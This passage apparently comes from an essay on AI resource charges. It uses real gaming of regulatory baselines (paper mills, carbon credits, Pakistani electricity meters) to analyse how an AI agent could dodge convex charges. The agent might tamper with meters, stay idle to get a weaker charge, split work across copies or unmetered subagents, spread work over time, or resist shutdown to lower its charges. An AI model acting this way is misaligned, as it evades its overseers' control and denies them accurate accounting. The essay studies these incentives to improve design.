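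Two paper mills in Maine made money this way. One of them, in Rumford, is described in *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) by FERC, the US energy regulator. The mill normally generated nearly all its own power. It joined a scheme that paid users for drawing less power from the grid than they had during a five-day baseline period. During those five days, the mill turned its generator down and spent about \$120,000 on replacement power. It then returned to normal operation and collected \$2.8 million over about six months for reductions it never made. The baseline hardly changed because the scheme excluded any day on which it accepted an offer to cut use, and the mill made a low-priced offer nearly every working day.

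FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) describes a mill in Lincoln that turned its generator down shortly before measurement began at seven each morning and up again just after it ended at six. This cost about \$10,000 over the five days, and the mill received \$379,000. In their settlements, both companies admitted the facts without admitting or denying fraud. The grid operator eventually raised the minimum price for offers from \$50 to \$121 per megawatt-hour, and the second mill's offers stopped succeeding.

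Users may inflate their baselines before a scheme exists. Under grandfathering, regulators give out permits in proportion to past use. Costello and Grainger (2022) show in *Grandfathering with Anticipation* that firms expecting such a scheme may pollute or extract more than they would if nobody ever planned to regulate them. In a simulation of a hypothetical market for nearly 5,000 high-seas fishing firms, this "race for allocation" left fish stocks and overall welfare lower than with no regulation.

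A common remedy is to use a baseline from before anyone knew about the scheme. Costello and Grainger doubt that this still works for natural resources, because users now expect regulation and past records may not exist. Designers of an AI agent are better placed if they have records of another system, or of people, doing the same job.

Costello and Grainger propose "Reverse-Grandfathering" as a remedy, which gives larger allowances to those who used less. It is easy to overdo. In the trial above, under the squared charge, an allowance that fell by 0.01 for every unit used would cut the agent's use from 10 units to four, and one that fell by 0.02 would cut it to zero.

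Another option is to base the allowance on output. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a proposal for emission permits for AI companies, favours this approach partly because allowances based on past emissions do less to encourage investment in efficient technology. But an agent that gets 10 units for every finished job and needs only eight has two left over each time, which gives it a reason to take on more jobs. Chen and Li (2025), in *Carbon Markets in China*, found a similar pattern in the regions with the strictest policies. Firms with output-based allowances cut their emissions per unit of output but increased their total emissions, while firms with allowances based on past emissions cut both.

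### Thresholds and credits

An allowance that drops sharply when use falls below a threshold can make wasteful use worthwhile. IEMA's *ETS rules increase cement emissions warns think tank* explains that under the European Union's carbon market rules, producers lost half their free permits if output fell below half its historic level. In *EU ETS free allocations and activity level thresholds*, Branger, Ponssard and colleagues (2015) found that cement plants with too little demand raised output to stay above the thresholds. They estimate that in 2012 this produced 6.4 million tonnes of unneeded clinker, the main ingredient of cement, or 5% of EU output. The thresholds cut free permits by 4%, whereas allocating permits in proportion to output would have cut them by 32%. An agent that loses its allowance when it uses too little has the same reason to run machines it doesn't need.

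Credits for reductions can have a similar effect. A United Nations scheme let factories earn carbon credits by destroying waste gases they would otherwise have released. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports that one plant's rate of production of sulphur hexafluoride, a powerful greenhouse gas, rose from a historical 2% to 16.9% after it began claiming credits. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants in a parallel scheme produced significantly less of another waste gas, HFC-23, in periods when destroying it earned no credits.

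The total damage is less certain. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reports on research finding that some HFC-23 plants got too many credits, after raising output in the years that set their baselines, while others got too few. These errors may have cancelled out. That would be little help to someone designing a single agent, because the agent might buy batteries to earn credit for returning them.

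### Influence over the meter and the price

An agent can also lower its charges by changing how the designers measure or price its use. If it makes the meter read half the true figure, a 10-unit job incurs a squared charge of 25 instead of 100. This saves 75 a period, as much as the equipment that halved its actual use. Under the fixed price, it would again save only 50. An agent that puts a low reading above everything else would tamper with the meter however many unmetered resources that took. Models in the token-charge experiments had no chance to change how their use was measured or priced.

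An agent whose objective depends on its actual resource use gains nothing from false readings. However, training normally rewards agents according to the readings, so designers can't assume a trained agent will have that objective.

An agent can influence the charge without tampering. If it values each unit at 20 and faces a charge of $kx^2$, it can get a payoff of at most $100/k$ a period. Suppose the designers start with $k = 1$ and plan to halve it whenever the agent does nothing useful, as in the cautious tuning procedure for finding a safe strength. The agent could get 100 in the first period by using 10 units. If it stays idle instead, $k$ falls to 0.5 and it can get 200 in every later period by using 20 units. It gives up 100 once and gains an extra 100 in each later period. An agent that cared only about the current period would have no reason to wait, but one that understood the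 procedure and planned ahead would stay idle to get a weaker charge.

Firms may already do something similar. Local governments in China base their carbon rules partly on local conditions and technology, and Chen and Li argue that this gives firms a reason to hide how easily they could cut emissions. After the government announced seven regional carbon markets in 2011, firms in regions with weak or moderate environmental policies increased their emissions. Firms in the strictest regions did not, and they produced more patents for carbon-related technology. The evidence for hiding is indirect, since only Beijing and Shenzhen counted as strict, and some firms could also expect higher emissions to earn them larger allowances.

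Designers could remove the agent's motive by fixing the coefficient before the agent starts work and not changing it in response to idleness. If their first guess was bad, they would have to keep it or correct it using evidence that the agent can't influence.

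## Can a rising charge be avoided by spreading use over copies or time?

An agent that can't influence the meter or the price may still be able to reduce its charge by splitting up the work. Suppose a job takes 100 units, and the designers charge each agent the square of its use in each period. One agent doing the whole job in one period incurs a charge of 10,000. Ten copies using 10 units each in that period incur 100 apiece, or 1,000 in total. If the ten copies also spread the job over ten periods, each uses one unit per period and the total charge falls to 100. Total use is 100 units in all three cases, so at a fixed price of 10 per unit the charge would be 1,000 however the agent divided the work.

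The rising marginal charge deters a single large user, but it also makes the first units in every new account the cheapest. With $n$ copies and $T$ periods, the squared charge on $X$ units is

$$nT\left(\frac{X}{nT}\right)^2 = \frac{X^2}{nT},$$

which falls towards zero as the agent divides the work more finely. Some convex charges have a floor. The marginal charge under $e^x - 1$ starts at 1, so 100 units always incur a charge of more than 100. Designers could give the squared charge a floor of 500 by adding a fixed price of 5 per unit.

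### How many copies?

Suppose each copy costs the agent 25 to run, counting the original as one of the copies. The total is then

$$\frac{10{,}000}{n} + 25n,$$

which is smallest at 20 copies, each using five units. For a charge of $kx^p$ and a cost of $F$ per copy, the best number is

$$n = X\left(\frac{(p-1)k}{F}\right)^{1/p}.$$

| Charge on each agent | Charge if one agent does everything | Best number of copies | Total at that number, with 25 per copy |
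|---|---|---|---|
| $10x$ | 1,000 | 1 | 1,025 |
| $x^2$ | 10,000 | 20 | 1,000 |
| $4x^2$ | 40,000 | 40 | 2,000 |
| $x^4$ | 100 million | 59 | about 1,960 |

A stronger deterrent can therefore give an agent more reason to copy itself. For a fixed job, multiplying a convex charge by a larger coefficient always increases this incentive. Raising the exponent may not, because the result depends on the charge at the small amounts each copy would use. Under $x^4/100$, which equals the squared charge at 10 units, the best number of copies is 19.

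The calculation changes if the agent can choose how much to take. When each unit is worth 20, a single agent under the squared charge stops at 10 units, for a net payoff of 100. A second copy would add another 100, less 25 for the copy itself, and so would every further copy, so total use has no limit even though each copy stops at 10 units. Raising the charge's multiplier $k$ does help here, because each added copy's payoff is $100/k - 25$, and replication stops being worthwhile once $k$ reaches 4.

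With $k = 1$, the convex charge is equivalent to a fixed price of 10 per unit, so the agent makes unlimited copies if a unit is worth more than 10 and no extra copies if it is worth less.

Copies may also use more in total than one agent would. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that adding parallel subagents (helpers an agent starts to do part of its work) gave a small gain over a single agent at several times the cost. On one hard task, subagents raised an OpenAI model's score from 47% to 77%, but a newer model scored 88% alone and gained only two points from them.

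That sort of waste wouldn't necessarily deter an agent under a per-agent charge. If ten copies needed 200 units for the 100-unit job, their squared charges would total 4,000, still well below the single agent's 10,000. Total use would have to more than triple before the ten copies were charged more than the single agent.

### A reason to keep running

A single agent that spreads the job over $T$ periods incurs a total charge of $10{,}000/T$. Adding a second period reduces the charge by 5,000, a third by about 1,670 and a hundredth by about 1. If running for an extra period has no downside of its own, the agent always gains by planning to run for longer.

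Because spreading work over time lowers a rising charge, the agent has a reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose it has 50 units of work left when it learns that its owners will shut it down after the current period. The charge would be 2,500 if it finished at once, but 250 if it spread the work over ten periods. If it has to finish, the nine extra periods are worth 2,250 to it. If it can abandon the job and finishing is worth 1,000 to it, the extra periods are worth 750. Under a fixed price per unit, the extra periods would not reduce the charge.

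Most agents already have some reason to resist shutdown. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it in a line Thornley quotes, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A convex charge per period gives even an agent that could fetch the coffee at once a reason to keep running longer, because fetching it slowly incurs a smaller charge. Resisting shutdown would also use resources, but if the charge is the square of use, spending 20 units on it in an otherwise idle period would incur a charge of only 400.

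*Laziness in AI*, an online proposal to penalize hard work, has a related problem because its penalty shrinks over time. Half of the AI's utility depends on keeping its work below a threshold in the first hour, a quarter on doing so in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. The AI would lose half its utility by working hard in the first hour but less than a thousandth by working hard in the tenth, so an AI with an ambitious project would do better to postpone it than to give it up.

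Charging an agent the square of its total lifetime use removes the gain from spreading work over time. But an agent that has used 100 units would face a charge of 201 for the next one, while a new copy would face a charge of 1. Unless the copy inherits the running total, the agent has a reason to hand its work to the copy.

### Budgets, frugality and unmetered helpers

A budget for each agent fails in much the same way. If every copy gets 10 units, ten copies can use 100, and a budget that renews each period lets one agent use 100 over ten periods. A rule that gives absolute priority to low total use is safer, provided the meter counts every copy. Dividing the work among copies then doesn't lower the total unless the copies work more efficiently.

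If the meter doesn't count copies at all, every form of charge fails. Even under a fixed price of 10, the agent saves nearly 1,000 by handing the whole job to an uncounted helper.

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the low-impact proposals, described this problem in *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015). Suppose designers tell an AI to achieve a goal using only a certain number of computer cycles. The AI could build a subagent that has the same goal but no limit on cycles, and it would keep to its own limit as long as building the subagent did not exceed it. Armstrong notes that limits on energy have the same flaw.

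### Armstrong's argument about impact penalties

Armstrong worked out the argument in most detail for penalties on an agent's impact, in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). His main target was attainable utility preservation, which Turner helped develop. Like the fourth priority in Nayebi's design, it penalizes an agent for changes in its ability to achieve other goals, because such changes usually mean it has gained or lost power.

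In Armstrong's example, a robot earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. Its penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red one. The short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red button, so a heavily penalized robot takes a long, winding route instead. However, it could build a second robot from nearby parts and send that one down the short corridor. The first robot would incur no penalty because it would be no closer to the red button than before.

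The trick works only if the first robot gives up some control. If the second robot would obey a shout of "go south", the first could get the red button pressed quickly, and the penalty would rise. Armstrong argues more generally that an agent can evade a penalty on what it *could* do by restricting its own future actions. For example, a robot that disabled its own ability to turn could walk straight past the red button without penalty.

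In a comment on *Appendix*, Armstrong's earlier post on how a subagent could get powerful, Turner called the subagent problem the main open challenge in impact measurement, but thought it came from a design choice that was probably fixable. Turner then proposed penalizing the agent for getting better at achieving its own goal, so that building a subagent that pursued the goal would usually count as a gain in power. Armstrong replied that the agent could program the subagent so that continuing to build it and pausing for a turn offered the same prospects, and so the penalty would still be zero.

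Another commenter thought designers would need something like human rules of responsibility. For example, if Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, who is to blame depends partly on Carl's age, and a simple formula is unlikely to capture such details. Turner disagreed, calling responsibility a red herring and saying simple measures had already worked in complex environments.

### Can anyone say what a subagent is?

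Armstrong doubts that designers can identify subagents well enough to ban them. He asks whether a corporation counts, or an employee the AI has won over, or a thousand pieces of code that occasionally communicate. In the button example, even a boulder rolling down the short corridor could replace the second robot, and it makes no sense to ask what a boulder would do if it decided to go south.

In *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), Armstrong tried to define subagents by how much information they process. In his example, a robot has to find a paperclip behind one of a hundred doors, and someone will announce the right door after the robot's maker has gone to sleep. A robot that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time, while one that understands the announcement always succeeds. The gap indicates how much the robot is doing for itself. Armstrong expected this definition to fail too, and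 warned that an AI could build a subagent that falls just outside any imperfect definition.

A participant in the discussion of *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* thought designers could avoid defining a subagent. They would only have to recognise the starting state, before any subagent exists, and have the impact measure reward the agent's ability to reach any other state. Creating a subagent would then trigger a penalty. Armstrong answered that this penalty might still be smaller than that for any other useful plan, and the participant agreed that designers would have to compare them.

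### What carries over to resource charges

Impact penalties of this kind measure what an agent could do, while a resource charge usually measures what it uses. If a subagent draws electricity in the same building, the building's meter counts it whether or not anyone classifies it as an agent. The dispute over definitions therefore matters less when designers can meter a whole building or cloud account, though it matters again when the work moves outside what they meter.

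Armstrong's argument applies more directly to a charge on resources under the agent's control. An agent with 100 batteries could give them to a subagent that shares its goal but takes no orders from it. The agent would then control no batteries, but all 100 would still serve its goal.

The effect of copying also depends on whose resource use the goal penalises. Armstrong points out that if a subagent inherits its maker's goal exactly, the penalty still applies to the maker's resource use. The subagent then has no reason to limit its own. If the goal instead penalises the use of whichever agent is running, each copy is charged only for its own use, so dividing the work still reduces the total charge.

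### Charging the joint total

Designers can remove the incentive to split use among copies by charging for their combined use. If the charge is the square of total use, 100 units incur a charge of 10,000 whether one agent uses them or fifty do, and if each copy also adds 25, a single agent is best. *COLLATOR* (2026) trains a language model to organise a team of agents. It similarly charges for the tokens the whole team uses, weighted by the capacity of the models, and adds charges for the number of agents, the links between them and the depth of the chain.

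Designers who want speed sometimes reward division deliberately. The developers of Kimi K2.5, a language model that can direct many subagents, measured its work in "critical steps":

$$\sum_t \left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right).$$

At each stage $t$, the formula adds the main agent's steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the main agent takes one step to divide a 100-step job equally among ten subagents, the formula gives 11, although the agents take 101 steps in all. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that K2.5 could start up to 100 subagents and its successor up to 300.

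*Avalon-M1* (2026) goes further and penalizes a team for hiring too few agents, to force the model to learn to work in an organisation. These methods are reasonable for training teamwork but would be poor at deterring acquisition. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) reports total tokens alongside its measure of speed, partly because redundant subagents can make the speedup look larger than it is.

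A joint charge works best when each agent bears all of it. Suppose several agents care only about their own payoffs, and each values a unit at 20. If each bears the full squared charge on the joint total, they stop at 10 units between them, as a single agent would. If each bears only a share in proportion to its own use, $n$ agents together take

$$\frac{20n}{n+1}$$

units. That is 18 units for nine agents, and always less than 20. Even this weaker version holds up well against replication, since the total can't quite double.

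The joint total has to include every helper, though, and leaving one out does more damage under a convex charge than under a fixed price. Moving 10 of the 100 units to an uncounted helper lowers the squared charge by 1,900, from 10,000 to 8,100. At a fixed price of 10 per unit, the same move would lower the charge by 100.

Counting too many agents together can make them refuse worthwhile work. If a company pools 50 unrelated agents that use two units each, the next unit adds 201 to the joint charge. An agent with a one-unit job worth 150 would refuse it, although under a separate charge the extra unit would add only 5. Each agent would also gain whenever another one stopped working, as the streetlamp controller gained when its neighbours used less. Designers therefore need a record of which agents are working on the same job, including any that those agents started.

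### Electricity meters in Pakistan

Pakistan has had trouble keeping a comparable record for households. Its electricity price rises with monthly use, and households that stay within about 200 units a month can get a subsidised rate. *The mirage of misused subsidies*, by a researcher at the Pakistani policy institute SDPI, describes how a household using 600 units a month can install three meters that register 200 each and receive a subsidy of roughly 30 rupees per unit, or 18,000 rupees a month.

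According to ProPakistani's *Bad news for citizens with more than one electricity meter* (2025), the government said that homes with more than one meter often use 700 to 800 units in total. An energy official quoted in The News' *Crackdown on power consumers using multiple meters on the cards* said that power company employees helped customers get the extra meters.

The number of customers on the subsidised rate rose from 9.5 million in the 2022 financial year to 21.5 million in 2026, according to APP's *2m electricity consumers register for subsidy under QR code system*. Extra meters probably explain only part of this. The power minister said that most customers using up to 200 units have solar power, which also lowers their metered use (Asghar, 2026, *Govt plans poverty-based electricity relief, reviews 200-unit threshold*).

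The authorities first tried to define a separate household by requiring a separate entrance, kitchen and electrical circuit for a second meter. In 2026 they began limiting the subsidy to one meter per identity card and linking connections to a national welfare database, as Aaj News' *How to verify your electricity subsidy via QR code* explains. *200-unit electricity subsidy QR registration* (Rehman, 2026) reported in late July that one power company had so far registered only about 2.3 million of its nearly 4 million eligible customers.

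The government has also promised the International Monetary Fund that from January 2027 it will replace the 200-unit rule with a subsidy based on welfare records, according to The News' *IMF assured of ending subsidy for 200 unit power consumers* (2026). Designers can't switch to a test of need in the same way, because they want to limit an AI agent's resource use itself. They could base the charge on the total use of all the agents that one customer pays for, which would cover copies on that customer's accounts but not a copy that somebody else had agreed to run.
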